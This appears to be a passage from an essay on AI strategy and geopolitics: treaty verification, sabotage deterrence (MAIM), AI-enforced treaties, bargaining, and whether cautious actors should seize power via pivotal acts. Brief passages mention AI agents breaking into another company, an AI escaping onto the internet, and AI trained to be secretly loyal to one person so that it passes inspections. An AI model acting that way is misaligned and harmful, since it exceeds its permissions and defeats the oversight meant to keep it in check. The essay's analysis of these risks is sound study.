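Rivals can lower h by making each step small and responding quickly. If a year of cheating has a 60% chance of bringing dominance, and the chance is the same each month, one month of cheating has about a 7% chance. Two powers that could check on each other every month would be much more likely to keep an agreement than two that discovered cheating a year late.

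In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year. If it kept the pledge, China could do the same, and each could continue for as long as the other did. Power stations take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so neither side could get far ahead before the other noticed. Limits on new chips might work similarly.

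This kind of conditional restraint works only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and can see what the other is doing. It fails if a rival can win in one step. MacAskill expects that laws meant to slow software improvements would be hard to enforce, and thinks these improvements alone could make AI vastly more capable.

An agreement could also take effect only when AI reaches some threshold, or "red line". Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether this would work. One pointed out that more concrete red lines have less to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. Another feared that setting red lines too early would hold back useful work. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Rivals can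 at least agree on whether someone has crossed a crude limit, such as a number of chips.

### Checking what a rival is training

The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while party to a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. An AI treaty could be easier to check, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three tasks for inspectors: finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of safety tests are genuine.

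*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check whether parties are complying with an agreement. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips did. Devices on the cables between chips could compare the data passing through with what the owner had declared. Power meters could show roughly how much computing took place, and inspectors could rerun part of the declared training to see whether it gave the same result. The other three methods are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and spying.

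Several imperfect checks may work quite well together. If each of the six had a 40% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one caught it. With only the three that rely on people, the chance would be 78%. The true figures could be lower, because a government that can frighten its engineers into lying to interviewers can probably also frighten them out of whistleblowing.

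In 2025, the methods that relied on people needed the least preparation. Many technical ones did not exist yet or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues expected cheats to be able to get around them until researchers made substantial progress. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still described AI as much harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

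Even excellent verification would have gaps. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing to avoid intruding on ordinary users, and a rival might find an important improvement that needs few chips. It might also hide a data centre or refuse to let inspectors in, although a treaty could treat refusal as a violation. Catching a cheat only helps if somebody then stops it. In the repeated game, detection doesn't deter a rival that expects to win before anyone can respond.

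### A majority strong enough to punish cheats

Christiano suggests that a majority may have to act together against anyone who gets ahead by unscrupulous means. This is more demanding than keeping up with a rival. Taylor's theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* doesn't require a majority to be better coordinated than its opponents. But to punish a cheat, its members must all agree on who cheated and share the burden, which Qin's neighbours repeatedly failed to do.

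Defence dominance also makes enforcement harder. If attackers need three times the resources of defenders, a coalition needs 75% of the world's resources to overpower everyone else. If attackers need ten times as much, the coalition needs 91%. The same advantage that would protect a cautious actor from a rival would therefore also protect a cheat from a cautious coalition. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips could do a lot to enforce an agreement without fighting, but only until the cheat learned to make its own chips.

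Members must also trust the coalition not to turn on them. If three powers have strengths of 3, 4 and 5 and none can make binding promises, any two could defeat the third, but the stronger of those two could then dominate the weaker. The weaker partner in any pair can foresee this, so it has a reason to keep all three in the coalition. If there is also a fourth power with a strength of 2, the other three can dominate it and still form a stable group afterwards, so it has much less protection. A cautious actor should therefore try to be a member that the coalition can't do without.

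### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect rival powers to halt voluntarily, because armed forces want the capabilities that a halt would forbid. They argue that even a treaty would be "toothless" without a way to verify it. They propose relying instead on fear of sabotage. If any state aggressively tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has deterred nuclear war.

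The sabotage could start with spying. A state might then secretly corrupt a rival's training data, openly attack the cooling systems in its data centres, or bomb the data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this standoff the default, because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying them could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, while still leaving them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

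In the repeated game, sabotage works by lowering h, the chance that cheating succeeds. If cheating would otherwise succeed 80% of the time and sabotage stops half of those successes, h falls to 40%, and patient governments can keep the agreement. The threat can work against a rival that has signed nothing and can't be trusted, but, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out, each side must be able to see what the other is building and disable it. Even if the threat works, a state might build a dangerous AI that its rivals didn't consider worth attacking.

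Many critics doubt that these conditions hold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal suggests. Rendall and colleagues don't know whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think either might take that risk if the other's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then it could be too late. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

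Secrecy causes another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so a saboteur can make an attack look like an accident. But a rival that doesn't know it was attacked won't be deterred from trying again, and one whose training fails by accident may think it was attacked. They propose that states make their readiness to attack widely known and agree in advance on which attacks count as more serious than others.

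Critics and supporters of the proposal also disagree about whether such threats are legitimate. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses MAIM for the research organisation RAND. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the proposal in AI Frontiers, quotes Rehman and his colleagues as calling the threats "unilateral and coercive", and replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression. Each side in a real dispute would probably describe its own sabotage as self-defence.

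Some researchers would rather make losing the race less disastrous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. If a country can survive and recover from its rival's breakthrough, the rival gains less from being first, and both have less reason to race. Resilience seems more reliable than sabotage for an actor that has the resources for it, because it works even if nobody saw the breakthrough coming.

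### Treaties that machines enforce

More advanced AI might solve some of these problems. In another essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a treaty that two countries build into all their police and military AI systems and robots. Each country would have to confirm that the other's machines really had the treaty as one of their goals, which could become possible if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. If either government then ordered its army to break the treaty, the army would refuse.

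AI systems might also make good inspectors before anyone trusts them to control an army. A human inspector who reads a company's code learns its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that examines the code on the premises and reports only whether the project complies. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a dangerous project together.

Such treaties require both sides to understand AI far better than anyone does today, and to be sure that the inspection covers every armed machine. They fail against a rival that can hide a secret loyalty in its systems. The two countries most need an agreement while they are racing to build advanced AI, but they can't use that AI to enforce it until someone has built it, so simpler agreements would have to hold until then. If AI enforcement does work, the treaty could last forever, and a cautious actor would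 have to be sure that it didn't settle questions people were still thinking about.

Rendall and colleagues add that being able to make binding commitments would help countries coerce one another as well as cooperate. The safe Pareto improvements described earlier might limit the damage from coercive threats.

### Sharing the future instead of gambling on it

Governments would have less reason to cheat if losing a race still left them with something. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it. Suppose two powers have 80% and 20% chances of winning a race, and the value of resources rises with their square root, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. If all the resources together are worth 1, the race is worth 0.80 to the stronger side and 0.20 to the weaker. A guaranteed split of 80% to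 20% is worth more to both, at 0.89 and 0.45.

The stronger side would accept any share above 64%, so the weaker could get up to 36%. But if the two sides wait until the stronger has a 99% chance of winning, it will insist on at least 98%. Rivals therefore have a wider range of deals they would both accept before anyone knows who will win. A cautious actor that expects its relative power to decline should bargain early, even if it doesn't yet know what it will do with its share.

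The winner must then keep its promise. MacAskill imagines the United States promising to share the power and benefits of superintelligence and to respect China's sovereignty. If China could verify that the United States was keeping its promise, it might let the United States develop superintelligence alone. He calls this "a hard ask". A loser might have a better guarantee if it controlled something the winner needed. MacAskill suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more of the factories that make advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They would lose that power once the winner could build its own factories.

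The square-root assumption suits actors who want a comfortable life for a limited number of people, but not those who want as many galaxies as possible to serve a doctrine and consider twice as many twice as good. Actors with such ambitions can still gain by trading if they want different things. Philosophers use the term "moral trade" for concessions that people exchange because their moral views differ.

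Suppose one power cares mostly about nearby space and another mostly about distant galaxies. There are 100 units of nearby space and 100 of distant space. The first power values a nearby unit at 3 and a distant one at 1, while the second values a nearby unit at 1 and a distant one at 3.

| Arrangement | Value to each power |
|---|---|
| A race that each has a 50% chance of winning outright | 200 |
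| An equal split of both regions | 200 |
| Each takes the region it prefers | 300 |

Neither would choose the race over the trade unless it thought it had a better than 75% chance of winning. Here the guaranteed share beats the gamble even though value rises in proportion to resources and the race destroys nothing.

A cautious actor has trouble with this kind of trade because it doesn't know what its resources are worth to it. It might trade away the distant galaxies and discover a century later that they mattered most. But it does know that it wants time, so it could agree to let a value-confident actor build its ideal society in one region if that actor left everything else undecided. The agreement would require a border that the value-confident actor couldn't cross later, and the cautious actor would have to accept whatever happened to the people inside it. Compensating rivals for dropping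 their plans could also encourage them to invent terrible plans.

### Agreements that expire

MacAskill proposes that major laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, which would let rivals cooperate without deciding everything now. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill recommends temporary agreements especially for questions where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space. During an intelligence explosion, 20 years could be far too long, so a law might instead expire after machines had done a certain amount of computing.

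His example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a US-led project. A country that fears a bad deal risks less by joining if it can renegotiate the terms later.

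An expiry date can also weaken restraint. If both sides know that an agreement will end in a particular year, neither has anything to lose by cheating in that last year. Because both can foresee this, neither has a reason to hold back the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An agreement with no fixed end but only a 50% chance of surviving each year needs a δ of 1 to be sustained in the repeated game, even with no chance of permanent dominance. It would be safer to let the other terms expire but keep the ban on racing in force until the parties agree on new terms.

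That safeguard also lets whoever benefits from the interim terms block any change. Temporary power can also become permanent without anyone breaking the rules. An organisation that runs the world's only AGI project for ten years could use that time to make itself indispensable, then win the vote on its renewal. MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, in which each period of security makes a longer one possible, applies to an interim authority as much as to a dictator. A review date protects people only if they can still say no when it arrives. Members could try to preserve that ability by keeping their own chips, experts and armed forces, but this would also make it easier for them to leave and race.

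### Rivals that want nothing

All of these bargains assume that the other side would gain from peace. A power maximiser might not, since it enjoys the race. In the repeated game, its payoff from mutual restraint is no higher than its payoff from mutual racing, so it will cheat however patient it is. A zealot who thinks any compromise is a sin would do the same. A shrewd negotiator might pretend to be either one to get a better offer, so a cautious actor shouldn't be too quick to believe that a rival can't be satisfied.

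Other actors can still deter a power maximiser, because it has something to lose. Suppose it holds 10% of the world's resources and will lose them all if it races and fails. It will race if it has a 30% chance of winning everything, but not if a coalition can cut that chance to 5%. If it holds only 1%, the coalition has to cut the chance below 1%. Deterrence is therefore hardest against a small actor that might make a sudden breakthrough. Others can't deter a zealot who doesn't mind losing everything, so they have to stop him physically.

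It would be easier to agree not to create an AI that values only growth. Almost everyone who wants anything else would be worse off competing with one, so even bitter rivals have a common interest in preventing it. But a developer might build one by accident, or because it seemed a useful weapon. Inspectors couldn't detect this by counting chips. They would have to be able to tell what an AI valued before it was strong enough to resist them.

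## Should cautious actors seize power first?

A cautious actor may face a rival it can neither bargain with nor hold off. If it is stronger now but expects to be weaker later, it has a reason to seize power while it still can.

The argument for seizing power first is that a value-confident actor that wins will arrange the future to suit its doctrine, perhaps permanently. A cautious actor that wins could use its power only to stop anyone else from doing that, let people deliberate for as long as they need, and then step down. On this view, a cautious actor that holds back leaves the decision to someone less scrupulous. Waiting for proof of the danger doesn't help, because a rival may hide its intentions until it is too strong to stop. Anyone who accepts the first four premises of the selection argument has already accepted most of this argument.

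Even if the argument works, it applies to few actors, because those already behind would probably lose and those that expect to stay ahead can safely wait.

### Why a declining power might fight

States have faced the same choice. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is wasteful, some division of whatever is in dispute should always suit both sides better than fighting. One reason they may still fight is a commitment problem, which arises when power is shifting.

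In his model, state A is rising and state B is declining. Each year A proposes how to divide a prize worth 1, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins the war keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win with probability p₁ this year and p₂ in any later year. War costs B a one-off amount c, and δ is the weight that both sides give to next year compared with this year. From next year, A will offer B only just enough to stop it from fighting. B can foresee this, so it attacks now, even if A offers it the entire prize this year, whenever

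δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 50% now and 70% from next year, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war costs B one year's prize. If one year's prize counts as 1, holding the whole prize forever is worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year and 0.2 a year afterwards, which is worth 2.8, so it fights. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave B 45% of the prize, worth 4.5 to B and 5.5 to A, but B can't trust A to keep offering that share once A is stronger.

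A slower shift could avoid the war. If A's chance rose to 70% by two points a year for ten years, A could compensate B for each small loss. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), finds that large, rapid shifts in power can also cause pre-emptive attacks and wars over things that affect future bargaining power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

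Neither side in the model is greedy or wrong about what the other wants. B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it has no reason to expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of more oil would have given it a lot of bargaining power. A cautious actor that strikes first may likewise be attacking a rival that never planned to attack it.

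The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders did fear Russia's growing strength, and Russia couldn't credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon thinks this mainly made Germany more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

A rising state can sometimes give away part of its new strength to prevent an attack by declining rivals. European powers used to do this through "compensation", in which a state that took territory let the others make matching gains. A cautious actor that races ahead in AI faces a similar problem, because its rivals become the declining side and have a reason to strike it.

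### When only America had the bomb

The United States was a declining power in this sense from 1945 to 1949. It alone had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was certain to build its own eventually. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. He hoped it would give in. John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

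Some officers held similar views, even after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the US Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear sites within a week if ordered to.

President Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators. Preventive war also faced practical objections. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response to an attack. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself force a surrender.

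The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Over the next four decades, it and the United States backed opposite sides in wars that killed millions, and they came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. But they never fought a full-scale war against each other, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

One case can't show that waiting was safer, since the Cuban crisis might have ended differently, but it does show how easily people can overrate a temporary lead. Advocates of war also tended to treat the end of the monopoly as a disaster in itself, but mutual deterrence followed, and it protected the United States too. This may not hold for AI, because a rival that caught up might soon pull far enough ahead to make deterrence useless.

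### When is striking first defensible?

Many philosophers who write about war distinguish pre-emption from prevention. Pre-emption means striking an enemy that is about to attack. They usually allow it if the enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and if waiting would make the danger much greater. Prevention means striking because the balance of power is shifting. They mostly reject it because the people on the other side have not yet done anything that would justify attacking them, and perhaps never will. Permitting prevention in general would also allow far too many wars, because most states have some rival that is growing faster.

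Some would make a narrow exception for rogue states. A state might qualify if it had an aggressive ideology and a record of violence, and was building weapons that would let it do much worse. These conditions concern how a state behaves, so a peaceful country that was merely getting rich would not meet them.

Being sure of its values doesn't make an actor a rogue, though one that had already attacked its neighbours and was training AI to impose its doctrine on everyone might count as one. But the exception would only justify disabling the dangerous project, not ruling the world afterwards, which would wrong billions of people who had threatened nobody.

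AI also makes it harder to tell whether a threat meets the conditions. Soldiers gathering on a border are good evidence of a coming attack, but training an AI to run a war may look much like training one to run a business. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, even though those should have been easier to check than software.

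### Is the gamble worth it?

Suppose the ethical objections could be met, and the cautious actor only wanted the best expected outcome. In this invented example, a fully deliberated future is worth 1 and a rival's lock-in is worth 0.2. An attempt to seize power succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is worth 0.8, because the seizure damages the deliberation that follows, and failure is worth 0.

Seizing power is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the rival locks in its values with probability q, refraining is worth 1 − 0.8q. Refraining is therefore better if the rival's lock-in is less than 65% likely. The table changes one number at a time.

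| Change | Seizing is better only if the rival's lock-in is more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Seizing succeeds 90% of the time | 35% |
| Seizing succeeds 30% of the time | 95% |
| Success is worth 1 | 50% |
| Success is worth 0.5 | 88% |
| The rival's lock-in is worth 0 | 52% |
| The rival's lock-in is worth 0.5 | Never |
| Failure is worth 0.2 | 55% |

The chance of success has the largest effect, and plotters tend to overestimate it. If the rival's lock-in were 40% likely, an actor that believed its own chance of success was 90% would seize power. If its true chance were 60%, the actor would give up a future worth 0.68 for one worth 0.48.

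A seizure of power that relied on AI would also depend on the AI doing only what its owners intended. A developer whose agents have broken into another company, as OpenAI's did, has little reason to assume a 90% chance.

The calculation also leaves out the options other than seizing power or waiting. If the rival's lock-in is 80% likely, doing nothing is worth 0.36, and seizing power looks better. But if better defences and a partial agreement could cut that probability to 50%, refraining would be worth 0.6. Seizing power therefore has to be better than the best alternative, which is seldom doing nothing.

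### Pivotal acts

AI researchers have argued about a version of this choice for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for acting in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He worries much more about an unaligned AI killing everyone than about a rival's doctrine, but his reasoning has the same structure. Because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If all the powerful actors hold back together, he argues, they only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide.

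The first developer to control such an AI must therefore use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and chose it to indicate roughly how much power the real act would need. He thinks no weak and safe AI could do anything comparable. An AI capable of such an act would be dangerous to run, and its makers would have to get it right the first time.

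Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that one unsafe project could cause human extinction, even if the first project to succeed were safe. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he denies that the first developer should therefore shut down the others by force. He expects a company to develop surprising capabilities on the way to AGI that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

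Critch also thinks that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and who will struggle to work with other institutions or trust new colleagues. Employees who leave will reveal the plan. People at other laboratories will then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they will take more risks to develop the technology first. If the original laboratory succeeds, its staff will feel pressure to use the technology quickly, before anyone can stop them.

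Critch accepts that humanity may need ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers building them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines several states and companies each providing part of an "immune system", with a more secure internet and devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down machines running rogue AI. He thinks this would be safer than leaving everything to one institution, though he doesn't predict that they will manage it.

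In a comment on that essay, Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected the plan sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. The challenge is fair, because a group of governments that can destroy any computer on Earth has much of the power that makes a single actor dangerous.

Events in 2026 partly support Critch. Pauses and a voluntary accord followed the accidents with AI agents, but the law Amodei wants did not. Persuading outsiders with evidence seems to work, but slowly. That may be fast enough if dangerous capabilities arrive over several years, but not if the first developer has only a few months before others catch up.

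### An alliance of democracies

A group of elected governments might have a better claim to act than one laboratory, because they would at least have to answer to their own voters. Supporters of an "entente" among democracies would use the lead that Amodei wants to preserve to gain military superiority. The alliance would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they stopped competing with it. This could shift power decisively without an invasion.

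Critics reply that nobody yet knows how to control the AI the alliance would be racing to build, so the race might have no winner. They say the alliance and China could agree to ban uncontrollable AI while competing with narrower tools. Supporters doubt that China would keep to a ban, and think letting an authoritarian state build such AI first is more dangerous than racing. Critics and supporters disagree mainly about how hard AI is to control and how well anyone could verify a ban.

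Fearon's model suggests that China, as the declining side, would have to trust the alliance to keep sharing the benefits after China could no longer insist on it. The faster the alliance pulled ahead, the harder that trust would be and the more reason China would have to sabotage the project.

Voters might also lose control of the alliance. Many coups have failed because too few soldiers and officials obeyed, but AI could do their jobs for whoever controlled it. AI developers could also train a system to be secretly loyal to one person, so that it passed every inspection until that person gave an order. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy and hack their opponents.

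Governments and companies can make it harder to seize power by requiring several people to approve sensitive uses of AI, letting outside auditors check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and training those systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A cautious group that meant to seize power for good reasons would have to weaken or evade these protections, and someone less scrupulous could then exploit the gap.

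### Would there still be a choice to protect?

Seizing power might defeat the cautious actors' own purpose, which is to keep the future open. Whoever takes over by force will have enemies and have to stop them from organising, which means watching people and restricting what they can build and probably what they can say. Citizens who fear their ruler are also unlikely to tell him that his whole project is a mistake.

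Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would need something like a world government, even if nobody used force to set it up. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he observes that many small choices in the same direction often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too difficult to undo. Stopping all such change for centuries would take much more control than preventing nuclear war. As one participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out, the authorities might have to allow research on Alzheimer's disease but forbid anything that let people live past 120.

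Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He quotes Stocker, who asked why people who could do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

A more modest reflection could avoid some of this. Ord would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could keep one or two countries from endangering everyone. Another participant in the discussion suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as reversing them remains possible in principle. The reply was that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if difficulty doesn't matter. Somebody would therefore have to decide how hard a change must be to undo before it is forbidden, which would give them a great deal of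 power.

Hanson's objection is strongest against a period of reflection that freezes society for millennia. It is weaker against a ban on a few specific acts, such as claiming other stars or building an AI to enforce one constitution forever. A cautious actor that took over the world to protect that long freeze would create the government Hanson warns about, without anyone's consent.

### What if everyone reasons this way?

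Anyone who thinks a rival will do worse can use the argument for seizing power. Suppose a cautious actor puts the chance of a value-confident rival's lock-in at 50%. That is below the earlier 65% threshold, so the actor should refrain. It then learns that another cautious group is considering seizing power, and it regards rule by that group as no better than the rival's lock-in. If it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the group will act if the rival doesn't, the total risk passes 65%, and it should strike first. The other group can reason the same way, so the two cautious actors may end up fighting each other, even though the risk from the rival alone would not have led either to seize power.

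Mistakes create a similar problem. Suppose ten cautious actors could each attempt a seizure, and the true chance of a rival's lock-in is 40%. Each makes its own estimate, and the estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Any one actor has about a 5% chance of estimating the danger at above 65%, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 39%, and with twenty actors it is 62%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about acting, who is often the one with the largest error.

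An actor that is ready to seize power should therefore ask why similar actors with similar information have held back. It could also agree with the others that none of them will act unless six of the ten approve. A mistaken seizure would then be extremely unlikely, provided that their mistakes were independent. But they might all rely on the same faulty intelligence, and consulting nine others would make the plan hard to keep secret.

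### Taking only enough power to block others

A cautious actor might instead acquire only enough power to stop anyone else from locking in the future. Carlsmith defends something close to this in an essay on how far people can trust one another's values. He considers the view that even slightly wrong values, pursued with enormous power, would ruin the future. He points out that anyone who follows this view consistently must distrust nearly every other human being, and eventually their own later self, whose values might have changed after they read a book or fell in love. They would have to conclude that only their own dictatorship, starting now, would be safe.

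Carlsmith takes this as a reason to question the argument. People live together without sharing exactly the same values, partly because nobody has enough power to impose theirs on everyone. He concludes that protecting goodness takes some hard power but not a dictatorship. A reader of his essay added that losing relative power isn't always a loss. Each person's share of power has shrunk as the world's population has grown, yet few people would be better off in a world with a tenth as many people.

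An actor needs much less power to stop a rival from locking in the whole world than to stop it from entrenching itself at home. Under the earlier rule for defence, if an attacker needs three times the defender's resources, an actor with more than 25% of the total can stop anyone from conquering it, and so from locking in the whole world. To stop a rival from entrenching itself at home, the actor would have to invade. Being able to invade everyone else at once would take at least 75% of the total, and an actor with that much could impose its own values on the world. An actor that doesn't want that much power therefore has to tolerate some local lock-in, including regimes that it finds terrible.

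A blocker's aims may also expand. After blocking an AI dictatorship, it might decide that a popular religious movement or a new medical treatment threatens the future just as much. Ancient Rome appointed dictators for emergencies, normally for no more than six months, until Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. A blocker can reduce this danger by announcing beforehand exactly what it will act against and by letting others decide when its emergency powers end.

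The blocker can also leave other actors strong enough to resist it. Suppose it holds 40% of the world's resources and three others hold 20% each. If attackers need three times the defender's resources to win, the blocker is safe even if all three combine, and it can't conquer any one of them by itself. If a new weapon cut that requirement to less than twice the defender's resources, the blocker could overrun them one by one. To remain only a blocker, it would then have to share the weapon or give up some of its lead.
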